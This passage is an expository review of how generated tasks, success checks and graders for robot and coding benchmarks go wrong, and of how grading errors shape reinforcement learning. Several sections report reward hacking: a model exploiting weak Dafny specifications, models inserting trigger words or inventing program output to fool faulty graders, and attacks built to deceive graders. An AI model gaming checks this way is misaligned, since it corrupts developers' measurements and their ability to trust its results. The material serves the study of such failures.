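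The disagreement between users matters more. If the first and third users judged the same tasks, they must have disagreed about at least 39% of them, and more if the third user passed any tasks that the first rejected. The study has no correct answers to check their verdicts against, so the first user may have been too lenient or the third too strict. Wang and colleagues say the pass rates are probably subjective and depend on how familiar each person is with robot simulations. The question was also vague. It covered whether a task was meaningful and interesting as well as whether the robot followed the instruction, so two users could agree on whether the robot followed the instruction and still give different verdicts.

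GenSim normally shows people only tasks that have produced a successful demonstration and passed the critic's check. If these 30 tasks had met both conditions, the users rejected between 20% and 59% of what the automatic checks had accepted. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of RoboGen's tasks that found far fewer faults, with 13 failures in the scene and 6 in the training signal among 155 tasks. That is about 12% of the tasks if none had both. The rate may be lower partly because those reviewers counted specific failures.

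### What the trained robots show

Policies trained on single GenSim tasks succeeded 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 76.6% for tasks written by people. Success rates on individual tasks ranged from about 28% for moving piles of small objects along a line to 99% for inserting coloured spheres. GPT-4's tasks therefore seem about as learnable as human ones, but this does not show that they are correct, for the same reason that a trial policy would not expose the fault in the cylinder task.

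Tests on a real robot give better evidence of the tasks' value, because success there does not depend on the generated code. Wang and colleagues trained policies in simulation, adapted them with a few real-world examples, and tested each policy ten times on each of 12 tasks.

| Training in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Tasks written by people | 39.2% |
| 50 tasks from GPT-4 | 46.7% |
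| 70 tasks from GPT-4 | 62.5% |

The generated tasks evidently helped, even though some may have been faulty. But the experiment varied the number and source of the tasks, not their quality, so it did not test whether 70 carefully inspected tasks would have done better than 70 unfiltered ones, or whether 50 fault-free ones would have been enough.

Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question and suggest measuring how much of a policy's weakness comes from instructions that don't match the task. They expect such errors to go unnoticed when a policy learns a single task, presumably because it can ignore the instruction and do the same thing every time. A policy that learns many tasks needs the instruction to tell them apart, so a stacking demonstration labelled "place the red cylinder on the red stand" would teach it the wrong meaning.

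### Tasks that a robot has to learn by itself

GenSim gets its demonstrations by having the robot follow targets in the code. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) generates tasks that a simulated robot must learn by trial and error, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Claude 3 Opus proposes each task and writes the scene, the reward and a separate function that checks whether the robot has succeeded.

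If the code fails to compile, the system returns the error message to the model for repair, for up to five rounds. If the code still fails, the system discards it and requests a new task. Once a task works, GPT-4o compares it with the ten most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interesting enough to keep. This second judgement is useful because the model that proposed the task was given only a small part of the archive.

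The robot then trains for about an hour on two GPUs. If the success function returns true, the task enters the archive as learned, and later tasks can build on it and on the trained robot. Otherwise, the model may simplify the scene or change the reward before the system records the task as a failure. A false negative could lead the model to make a sound task easier than necessary. A false positive archives a task the robot hasn't learned, and later tasks may build on it, as with errors in Voyager's skill library.

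The success function is separate from the reward. For a robot learning to run forward, the reward might measure speed at every moment, while the success function checks whether the robot has crossed a line. Faldor and colleagues argue that the success function is harder to exploit because training does not optimise it.

Even if training doesn't optimise the success function, the function can still be wrong. In one task from the experiments, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The success function only checks whether the robot is touching the wall, so a robot that drives into the side of the wall passes. In another task, the robot has to knock down a tower until no blocks remain stacked. The function allows a height difference of one block, so two blocks that are still stacked would just about pass.

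Checks written by people can have similar faults. An audit cited by Li and colleagues found 22 bugs in seven benchmarks for simulated robots. One benchmark counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin.

To measure the accuracy of the success functions, Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people videos of the robot's attempts along with the task descriptions. The viewers' verdicts matched the functions' 72.7% of the time, but chance could account for much of that agreement. In the run that the paper describes in most detail, the functions passed 16 of the 22 tasks on which a robot trained. If they had passed the same proportion of the videos, and viewers had passed that proportion at random, the two would have agreed about 60% of the time. The overall figure also doesn't show whether the functions were mostly too lenient or too strict, and some disagreements may have been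 the viewers' mistakes.

### Judges that watch the robot

Faldor and colleagues also tried using vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to judge success. The models were not accurate enough in preliminary tests, so the system relies on code. But code works best when success depends on quantities the simulator stores, such as positions and contacts, and it is hard to write a function that decides whether a pile of boxes looks like an elephant.

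Later generators use visual judges. In *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), one model writes a program for a two-armed robot, and a vision-language model watches the simulated run, looks for failures and suggests corrections. The first model uses this advice and the simulator's log to revise the program. Li and colleagues report that the average success rate on ten tasks was 62.1% without feedback and 71.3% with both the advice and the log.

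As a judge of success, however, the observer was very poor. On 130 selected recordings, its accuracy was 43.1%. By Li and colleagues' reading of the results, it approved 61 of 101 failed runs. Together, these figures imply that it approved 16 of the 29 successful ones:

| Actual result | Runs | Approved by the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 29 | 16 (55%) |
| Failure | 101 | 61 (60%) |

By the odds rule from the first section, approval multiplies the odds of success by 55/60, or about 0.9. A run that this observer approved was slightly less likely to have succeeded than one chosen at random, and a judge that rejected everything would have been right 78% of the time. The observer's advice may still have been useful, because an observer can point out a slipping object without being able to judge whether the whole task succeeded. But most of the improvement may have come from the simulator's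 log.

Newer visual judges do better but still make many mistakes. FailBench tests them on robots' attempts to handle objects. It scores them by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 judges scored 0.77, and that none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact between parts. The survey also finds that these judges lean towards accepting failures. One of the most accurate judges it covers assessed a robot's progress at 90 points and was right at 84 of them, and all six errors were false positives.

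### Checking the success function against something else

*AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the success function first and use it as a guide for the rest of the task's code. In a small test, between 64% and 96% of the resulting tasks ran, depending on the model and prompt. This order helps keep the parts of a task consistent, but a misunderstanding in the success function can spread to all the other parts.

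Gong and colleagues also have a vision-language model judge recordings of the robot, and they monitor how often it agrees with the success function. The function checks only the start and end of a run, so it cannot detect how an object reached its destination. This matters because a robot trained with one of their methods learned to push objects it was supposed to pick up. A vision-language model that is shown the whole motion could detect this.

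Policies for eight generated tasks ran on a real robot, with 30 attempts each and no real-world training data, and succeeded 44% of the time on average. A real trial exposes faults that don't appear in simulation, but a failure doesn't show whether the task, the simulated physics or the training caused it.

Some generators compare the instruction with the success condition. In *RoboLab* (2026), a language model checks the two on six points, including whether they refer to the same objects, spatial relations and quantities. It then classifies the pair as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. This check could catch the cylinder task, or an instruction to move "all" the blocks when the code requires only one. The model works from the text and code alone, so it can only estimate whether a robot could do the task.

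PyRUA-DataFarm, a generator that Li and colleagues describe, divides the work between roles. One role writes the success check, which then stays fixed while another writes the program that performs the task. The program must pass that check from new starting positions, and an independent reviewer examines every recorded run. Policies trained on 100 of these simulated runs per task succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human-controlled runs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks.

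### Audits by other agents

In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had coding agents build whole simulations, including the physics of pouring wine and welding steel. This gives the model that writes the task even more control over the evidence used to check it. An agent may replace a missing mechanism with an animation or tune the physics until a result looks right. An object can also appear in an image of the scene without having any physical effect.

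Four auditing agents read the code, repeat the experiments and report faults, which the first agent has to fix. The process runs for three rounds. One auditor tries to break the simulation using only movements that the robot is allowed to make. According to Li and colleagues, this auditor found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations.

Six more auditors examine each task, including its success check, which must depend only on the physical state of the simulation and not on a visual judge. The auditors look for both false positives and false negatives. Aggarwal and Welleck give the example of putting a ball in a cup, where a check would produce a false positive if it accepted a cup placed upside down over the ball, and a false negative if it required the ball to rest at the exact centre. Claude Opus 5.5 writes the task and also acts as every auditor, so the auditors may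 repeat the writer's misreading despite their different instructions.

The system requires the agent to show only that each step of a task is physically possible, sometimes with outside help, whereas GenSim requires a complete solution. To show that a robot can uncap a marker, for example, the agent has the hand hold the marker while an invisible force pulls off the cap. Aggarwal and Welleck chose this rule because they wanted tasks that current models cannot solve. Under this rule, a task could pass because each step works separately, even if no robot can perform the steps in sequence.

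That makes the benchmark's results harder to interpret. None of the three models evaluated solved any of the 25 test tasks, and the best one earned no reward on 16 of them. Anthropic's advice to suspect the task when a strong model fails every attempt is less useful here, because the tasks are meant to be too hard. On 25 easier tasks, the best model solved 32%, and 44% were solved by at least one model, so many of those tasks are solvable. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether the 16 test tasks that earned the best model no reward are difficult or broken.

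## When the statement and the grader ask for different things

Finding out whether a task is difficult or broken requires comparing its statement with its grader. A task is sound if the grader accepts exactly the solutions that the statement allows, and at least one such solution exists. Without the second condition, an impossible statement paired with a grader that rejects everything would count as sound.

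The task from the first section, in which totals.py prints each customer's total with the largest first, can be unsound in four ways:

| Defect | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The grader requires something unstated | It looks for a function named sum_orders, a name that the statement never gives | Correct scripts fail |
| The grader omits something stated | It sorts the printed lines before comparing them | Scripts that print the customers in the wrong order pass |
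| The grader contradicts the statement | It expects the smallest total first | Correct scripts fail and wrong ones pass |
| Nothing can satisfy the grader | It compares the output with a file that doesn't exist | Every script fails |

A solver can still pass a contradictory grader by ignoring the statement, so *ImpossibleBench* could use such graders to catch models exploiting tests. Contradictions also arise by accident. In one task that *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes, the statement specifies a function that takes an Element object, but the test passes it a Document.

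*TestJack* (2026) describes a task using three sets: T, the behaviour that the tests check; P, the behaviour that the task requires; and R, the behaviour of the reference solution. In a well-formed task, T ⊆ P ⊆ R. R is usually larger than P because a programmer has to make choices that the statement leaves open, such as what to call a helper function. If a test checks one of those choices, T extends outside P, and the grader requires something unstated. Anything in P but not in T is a requirement that the grader doesn't check. The reference solution passes in both cases, so running it doesn't reveal either defect.

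### Requirements missing from the statement

Hidden tests are fair only if the solver could have known what they would require. *Relic* (2026) gives the example of a program that must read all valid JSON files. A test may use a JSON file that the solver has never seen. But if the statement asks for JSON and CSV, a test that needs YAML support adds a requirement. So does a test that accepts only one unstated wording of an error message, as in the moto task from SWE-Gym.

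A statement does not have to spell out everything, though. *TestJack* also counts requirements that follow from the statement together with the project's documented behaviour, and people can disagree about what follows. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) avoids much of this disagreement by looking only at names, file paths and literals (exact values such as the text of a message), which a program can find in the tests. Its audit is static, meaning that it reads the tests without running them, and works in five programming languages. It classifies every name, path and literal that a test depends on to find those the statement leaves out. On held-out data, its precision was 89.2% and its recall 92.9%.

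Ding applied the audit to SWE-Milestone, a coding benchmark with 98 graded milestones. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or path that the statement did not give and that a solver could not infer. Agents failed build units with such a dependency in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. (A build unit is a group of files that the computer compiles together.)

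Some of that gap could arise because the affected units were harder in other ways, but a second experiment gives more direct evidence. Ding took the reference solution and withheld one hidden name from it, and in 126 of 128 cases the unit's tests no longer compiled. Since none of the tests can run when they don't compile, a solver that misses one unstated name can lose credit for behaviour unrelated to that name.

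Removing the affected tests did not much change the order of the benchmark's leaderboard, but it shifted scores within individual projects. The tests had favoured agents that reproduced the names in the original code. Some agents may do this because they saw that code in training, in which case the benchmark partly measures memorisation.

The audit probably understates the problem, because a test can also require unstated behaviour, such as rounding down, without depending on a specific name, path or literal. The defect's frequency seems to depend on how developers made the tasks. In four other benchmarks, Ding found it in a third or more of the tasks where the statement was release notes or a model's summary, and in almost none where developers had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Release notes tell users what has changed, so they naturally leave out names that only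 the tests use.

Language models can look for unstated behaviour as well as unstated names. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) had a GPT model and a Claude model read each task, and flagged it only if both found that the tests required more than the statement specified. On tasks not used to develop the prompt, the pair flagged 65 of 67 defective tasks that OpenAI had excluded, but only 35 of 45 from SWE-bench Pro, where the statements are longer and give more names and messages. The GPT model alone found 94% of the defective tasks but also flagged 18% of the sound ones. Requiring agreement removed most of these false alarms, but the Claude model alone did as well as the pair.

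Both models also flagged four tasks that were supposed to be sound, pointing in each to a choice that the statement left open but the tests required to be made a particular way. Nearly all the top submissions had still passed these tasks, apparently because most agents make the expected choice anyway. The tasks are unsound by the strict definition, since a correct solution that made a different choice would fail, but they do little harm in practice as long as solvers make the expected one.

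### Requirements missing from the grader

A grader that omits a requirement is harder to notice, because solvers who pass have no reason to report a problem. *Veritas* (2026) used an auditing agent to look for such omissions in existing benchmarks. The agent read each grader's code and wrote incomplete solutions that should fail. On DeepSWE, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference patch with one block of changed lines removed.

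Graders of scientific tasks also omitted checks. One never ran the solver's analysis script and passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers. Another graded a method for pricing options, which are financial contracts whose holder can choose when to exercise them, but never checked the boundary that determines when exercising is worthwhile.

Because agents produced the audit's findings, *Veritas* includes checks against invented ones. A second agent tries to refute each finding that comes from reading the code, and the study counts a finding as confirmed only after testing it by running code. The 36 DeepSWE tasks were confirmed this way. Like Rajan's attacks, these findings show which tasks are vulnerable but don't measure how often ordinary solvers submit such patches.

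### Writing the statement to fit the tests

Most of these mismatches arise because developers take the statement and the tests from different sources. One remedy is to write the hidden tests first and then write a statement describing the behaviour they check, as *E2E-SWE* (2026) does in its benchmark, where agents build whole programs.

Two model reviewers then examine each task. One compares the tests with the reference program without seeing the statement, and checks that the tests cover the main features and don't depend on how the program is written. The other compares the tests with the statement without seeing the program. Withholding the program is sensible because a reviewer who had seen it might take the choices in it for granted and not notice that they are missing from the statement.

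After these reviews, coding agents attempt the task, and the developers examine the failed tests. *E2E-SWE* notes that this can expose defects that are hard to find by reading. If several agents independently fail a test because they all made the same reasonable choice, the test is probably too strict.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used three models from different families to judge whether each statement gave a competent engineer everything needed to pass the hidden tests. The models saw the statement and the tests, but not the reference patch. All three had to approve the same text, and they did so for all 4,404 statements in the finished benchmark. They considered 575 of these tasks hard but fair, although no solver had succeeded on them without seeing the tests.

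Those 575 verdicts are difficult to confirm. The writers and reviewers had all seen the tests, as the study acknowledges, so a sentence may have looked clear to them because they already knew what it meant. Fitting the statement to the tests also assumes that the tests are right. If a test contains a bug, a writer may describe the bug as a requirement. The statement and grader then agree, and the task is sound by definition, but a solver learns something nobody wanted from it.

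ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, largely avoids written statements. The solver receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. If the documentation doesn't mention how the program handles an empty file, the solver can try one. Models write the tests, and each test has to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a later set of 50 tasks built on the same idea, still adds controls for unfair, duplicate and exploitable tests. In its pipeline, model judges look for defects, repair agents fix them, and people make the final decision. Running the original program shows the solver the right output for any input it tries, but not which inputs the tests will use.

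### When models write the grader

In many generated tasks, a model writes the grader from the statement alone. *VerifierBench* measures how well models do this. For each of 222 tasks, an agent receives the statement and environment that a solver would have, and writes a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution. It can test the grader on solutions it writes itself, but it doesn't see the benchmark's solutions or the original grader. The solver has to call software tools with the right arguments in 95 of the tasks, change the state of an environment, such as a bank's records, in 80, and fix a bug in 47.

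The benchmark then runs each grader on 4,993 prepared solutions, of which 1,566 are valid and 3,427 are invalid. The valid ones include the reference solutions and 1,344 variants that use different formatting, code or steps. The invalid ones include unfinished solutions, near misses, solutions that break something else, and 798 attacks designed to deceive the grader.

The original graders also needed checking. Yin, Chen and colleagues, who built the benchmark, ran each grader repeatedly to see whether its verdicts changed. They also removed individual checks from each grader to see whether its verdict on any of the prepared solutions changed. They confirmed defects in 45 of the 267 tasks they started with and excluded those tasks. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

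All 19 models wrote graders that rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. The table shows five of the models.

| Author of the graders | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
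| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |

On average, the graders accepted 79.2% of valid solutions to the tool-calling tasks, 40.2% of valid bug fixes, and 27.7% of valid solutions that changed an environment's state. There are usually many ways to reach the right state, and a grader has to accept all of them.

By the odds rule from the first section, when one of GPT-6 Astra's graders accepts a solution, the odds that the solution is valid rise by a factor of at least 12 (67.4 divided by 5.4), which is more than for the imaginary grader in that section. Acceptance is therefore quite informative on this mixture of solutions, and much more so than rejection.

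Most false rejections came from graders that rejected everything. In a separate set of runs, 68 to 75 of GPT-6 Astra's 222 graders did so, depending on the settings, and the rest rejected few valid solutions. A developer with one trusted solution can find all such graders by running the solution through each one. That check missed the over-strict tests in SWE-Gym, but it would have removed most of the false rejections here.

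One of the useless graders was for a task in which a bank's agent must submit a credit-card application and record why a customer is closing an account. The grader rejected any solution that used an operation missing from its list of permitted ones. The list omitted a harmless query for the customer's past disputes, although the task's instructions allowed it. All nine valid solutions used the query, so they all failed.

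The model that wrote this grader had tested it with a solution that did not use the query either. Yin and colleagues examined 16 graders with unjustified checks like this one and found two reasons why the models' tests had missed the problem. For eight graders, the tests used only solutions that the faulty check allowed. One grader for Django, for example, rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, and the model had only tried patches to other files. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have repeated the assumption that produced the mistake.

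For the other eight, the model never got its grader to accept a complete solution. It submitted the grader anyway and said in its final message that the testing was incomplete. This happened partly because models could run code in the environment only 20 times per task, for both exploration and testing. In one setting, GPT-6 Astra used all 20 runs on 4 of the 127 tasks with this limit at low reasoning effort and on 77 at higher effort, while its overall accuracy barely changed.

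Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition in a grader back to something in the task, then testing it with a solution that varies whatever the task leaves unspecified. They did not test whether this works. They chose the 16 graders to explain known failures, so the even split between the two causes does not show how common either is. They also generated graders only once for each model and setting, and ran no significance tests. Scores depended heavily on the software around the model. On a scale where random verdicts score 0 and perfect ones 100, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12.2 points higher in its developer's own coding tool than in the common one, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.6 points lower in its developer's tool.

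Model-written graders can also be too lenient. *TestSuiteBench* (Vechev, 2026) evaluates tests that coding agents wrote for 165 complete applications from detailed specifications. Each application had an average of 74 mutants, altered versions that each break one requirement. Even the best agents' tests caught fewer than 60% of the mutants, often because the tests lacked the necessary combination of inputs. These results are compatible with those of *VerifierBench* because its invalid solutions include obvious failures, such as doing nothing, while each mutant is a working application with one small fault. In *TestSuiteBench*, 12% of the individual tests failed on the reference program. Developers have to remove such tests before using a grader that requires every test to pass, because otherwise it would reject correct programs.

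A clearer statement helps tests catch more bugs and reject fewer correct programs. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) used eight functions from Python's standard library, whose correct behaviour is known. Models had rewritten them from deliberately vague requests, producing 15 buggy programs and 17 correct ones. Tests based on a specification caught every bug and rejected no correct program. When a model was only told to think of edge cases, its tests caught 83% of the bugs but rejected 68% of the correct programs. The sample is small, but the result is easy to explain, because a vague request leaves the right answer open in edge cases and the model has to guess it.

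### Websites with missing buttons

A task can also be unsound because the environment makes it impossible. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 500 websites for training browser agents. The websites came with 6,842 tasks, each with a completion condition that software checked against the website's database. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible before repair.

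The websites had an average of 12.4 defects each, of four kinds. Structural defects are broken links and unreachable pages. Semantic defects include placeholder text and invalid values. Consistency defects include a product having different prices in the catalogue and the basket. Feasibility defects are missing controls or steps that a user needs to complete a task. These were less common than structural and semantic defects, but the most likely to block a task.

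Fixed rules can find broken links, invalid database records, and page elements with no connection to the data. But a shop can pass all these checks and still have no button for applying the discount that a task requires. The method therefore adds verifiers that look for defects in meaning, consistency and feasibility, and each attaches a confidence to every defect it reports. If several report the same defect, the system takes a weighted average of their confidence. For example, if one verifier with a weight of 2 is 90% confident and another with a weight of 1 is 60% confident, the combined confidence is (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6) / 3, or 80%. The average excludes verifiers that found nothing, so a confident false alarm from a single verifier keeps its full score.

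The system repairs one defect at a time and then checks again, because a single pass would miss defects that the repairs introduce or uncover. For instance, a new checkout page adds links and prices that may also be wrong. The system ranks defects by how serious they are, how many other defects depend on them, how many pages and tasks they affect, and how hard they are to fix. It is supposed to stop only when no critical defect remains and every task has a sequence of actions that satisfies its completion condition.

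Repair raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%, but a feasible task can still be unsound. If the instruction is to cancel the cheapest order but the completion condition accepts any cancelled order, the task is feasible, and an agent can earn the reward by cancelling the wrong one. GenSim's cylinder task was also feasible but unsound.

### A valid proof of the wrong specification

Formal verification removes one source of grading errors. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that benchmarks should use it because no finite set of tests can separate correct code from code that is merely plausible. The programmer writes a specification, a precise description of what the program must do, in a language a computer can check. A proof checker then confirms that the program meets the specification on every permitted input.

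Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, give a small example in Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the language Rust. A function adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and its specification has two parts:

```
requires n >= 0
ensures result == n*(n+1)/2
```

The first line is a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and the second is a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. The function keeps a counter i and a running sum, both starting at 0. Each pass through the loop raises i by one and adds the new i to the sum. To prove the postcondition, the programmer supplies two invariants, facts that remain true throughout the loop: the sum equals i(i+1)/2, and i is at most n. Both hold at the start. If the first holds before a pass, it holds afterwards, because i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2. The loop ends when i reaches n, so the sum is then n(n+1)/2.

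The proof is only as useful as the postcondition. The next table keeps the function and changes the specification.

| Specification | What else would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The result equals n(n+1)/2 | Only functions that return the correct sum |
| The result is at least n | A function that simply returns n |
| The result is at least 0 | Any function that returns a natural number |
| Any postcondition, but the precondition requires n to be negative | Any function, because no natural number is negative |

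The correct function satisfies all four, so, as with tests, developers also need to try programs that they know are wrong.

Feedback from the checker doesn't help with this problem. *EXVERUS* repairs failed proofs by having a language model search for counterexamples, concrete values for which a step of the proof fails. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, one counterexample was a list containing −1 twice, with 0 as the largest number so far. A trivial specification produces no such failure, because the program satisfies it.

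In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used GRPO to train open models to write verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The tasks came from a collection of ordinary programming exercises. The share of the reward that the model earned rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. On inspection, much of this apparent improvement was suspect, because the model had learned to exploit gaps in weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

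Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications and trained on the rest, this time letting the model see the checker's response and try again. The pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results come from different tasks and training methods, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first gain came from exploitation.

Writing a good specification can be hard even for experts. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which verified an advanced mathematical result in the proof language Lean. A team of mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean.

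## What wrong grades do to the model being trained

In Tan's Dafny experiment, a model earned more and more reward by exploiting weak specifications. Most wrong grades are harder to notice. A test misses a bug or requires a detail that the task didn't state, and the training method treats the resulting grade as correct. The harm depends on whether the grader accepts wrong code or rejects correct code, and on whether it repeats the same mistake.

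A grader with random errors occasionally reverses a verdict by chance, so a misgraded program will probably get the right grade if the model submits it again. A persistent error recurs every time. If the three tests of an MBPP exercise miss a bug once, they miss it on every attempt, and the hidden test in the moto task rejects every fix whose error message has different wording. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of attempts, but a persistent false positive keeps rewarding the same mistake.

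### One wrong program among eight attempts

GRPO converts each attempt's reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt:

advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Two are correct and pass, one is wrong but passes, and five fail. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. The wrong program that passed gets the same advantage as the two correct ones because it received the same reward.

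The next table compares this with two other ways of grading the same eight attempts.

| Grades | Each accepted attempt | Each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct programs pass and all six wrong ones fail | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One wrong program also passes | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Only one of the correct programs passes, and all six wrong ones fail | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The false positive raises the wrong program's advantage from −0.58 to +1.29, and the two correct programs are reinforced less. The false negative lowers a correct program's advantage from +1.73 to −0.38, but the other correct program is reinforced more. If the grader rejects that one as well, all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. A false positive does the most damage when both correct programs are rejected, because the wrong program is then the only one accepted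 and its advantage is +2.65.

### Random errors and the speed of learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how random grading errors affect GRPO. Its main measure is J, the share of correct programs the grader accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts. The imaginary grader from the first section, which accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, has a J of 0.85, while a grader that guesses has a J of 0.

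On average, a correct attempt earns a reward equal to the first share, and a wrong attempt earns one equal to the second. Subtracting the group's average leaves the difference between them unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ. In the simplest version of the theory, the share p of attempts at a task that are wrong changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²,

where η sets the size of the training steps. The other factors are positive as long as the model gets some attempts right and some wrong, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong attempts gradually die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, training has no systematic effect. According to the theory, random errors therefore change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J stays positive. The formula also gives zero when p is 1, because a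 model that never solves a task has no correct attempt to reinforce.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems, reversing some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Solved after training |
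|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The results change direction at a J of zero, as the theory predicts. In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives, which the formula can also explain. On a task where 12.8% of attempts are correct, J/σ is about 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives but only 0.68 if they are all false positives, because frequent undeserved rewards raise the standard deviation.

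The prediction about the model's final performance is less certain. Models trained with noisy grades were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up with more training. A developer whose budget didn't allow more training would have a worse model either way.

An average J can also hide persistent errors. A test suite with an overall false-positive rate of 10% may still accept one particular wrong program every time.

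### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied graders whose errors follow a pattern that a model can discover. They trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers software can always check, and added faults to the grader. With an accurate grader, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

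Accepting 20% of wrong answers at random, or rejecting half of the right ones, slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect. When the grader rejected right answers that contained a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then caught up. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every right answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both still learned to do the sums.

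False positives that followed a pattern were more harmful. One faulty grader accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so almost all attempts earned the same reward and learning stalled. Another accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it but mostly still did the arithmetic properly, and their accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with accurate grades. When the word was "python", they wrote something resembling a program and invented its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

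To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that attempts containing a pattern would have received from an accurate grader. If the average is positive, the pattern tends to accompany good answers, and rewarding it usually causes a plateau. If the average is negative and the pattern is already common before training, the model collapses. If the average is negative but the pattern is rare, the pattern tends to disappear, because the accurate part of the grading discourages it before it can spread.

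The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses, limiting it to one side of the correct answer, the grader made fewer errors at first but training went worse, particularly for OLMo. The remaining errors all pushed the model in the same direction.

Egashira and colleagues mostly prevented the plateaus by using an accurate grader for one training step in ten, but they had to use it for every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python".

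These experiments show what persistent errors can do, but each fault was the same in every task, so a model could learn one trick and use it everywhere. Weak code tests usually have a different gap in each task, so a model has much less to learn from them.

### Training on tests that miss mistakes

Zhang measured the effect of such gaps in the MBPP tests, using errors the tests already contained. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analyses in writing before seeing the results. The experiment compared pairs of models that differed only in the tests that decided their rewards. One model in each pair trained with the original MBPP tests, and the other with the extra tests from the EvalPlus project instead.

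Zhang trained a Qwen model, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each run used GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with eight attempts per group, and Zhang repeated the training five times with each set of tests. Zhang then tested the trained models on 292 new tasks from MBPP and HumanEval, always grading with the extra tests.

In the main comparison, the Qwen models trained with the extra tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The upper bound on this gap, at 95% confidence, was 0.75 points, half of what Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest tolerable loss. This rules out a large loss in this setting. A meaningful loss is still possible, because training with either set of tests raised the score by less than 3 points, and 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain.

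Rewards during training were 8.37 points higher with the original tests, so a developer looking only at rewards would have chosen those tests even though they were weaker.

Zhang also predicted where the false positives would occur. Before training, each model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this share had a correlation with their ranking by false positives during training of 0.80 for Qwen, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models, where 1 would mean the same order. On the tasks this audit flagged, 45.9% of Qwen's rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. About half of all the false positives came from 18 of the 250 tasks, so a developer could start by repairing the tests for those 18.

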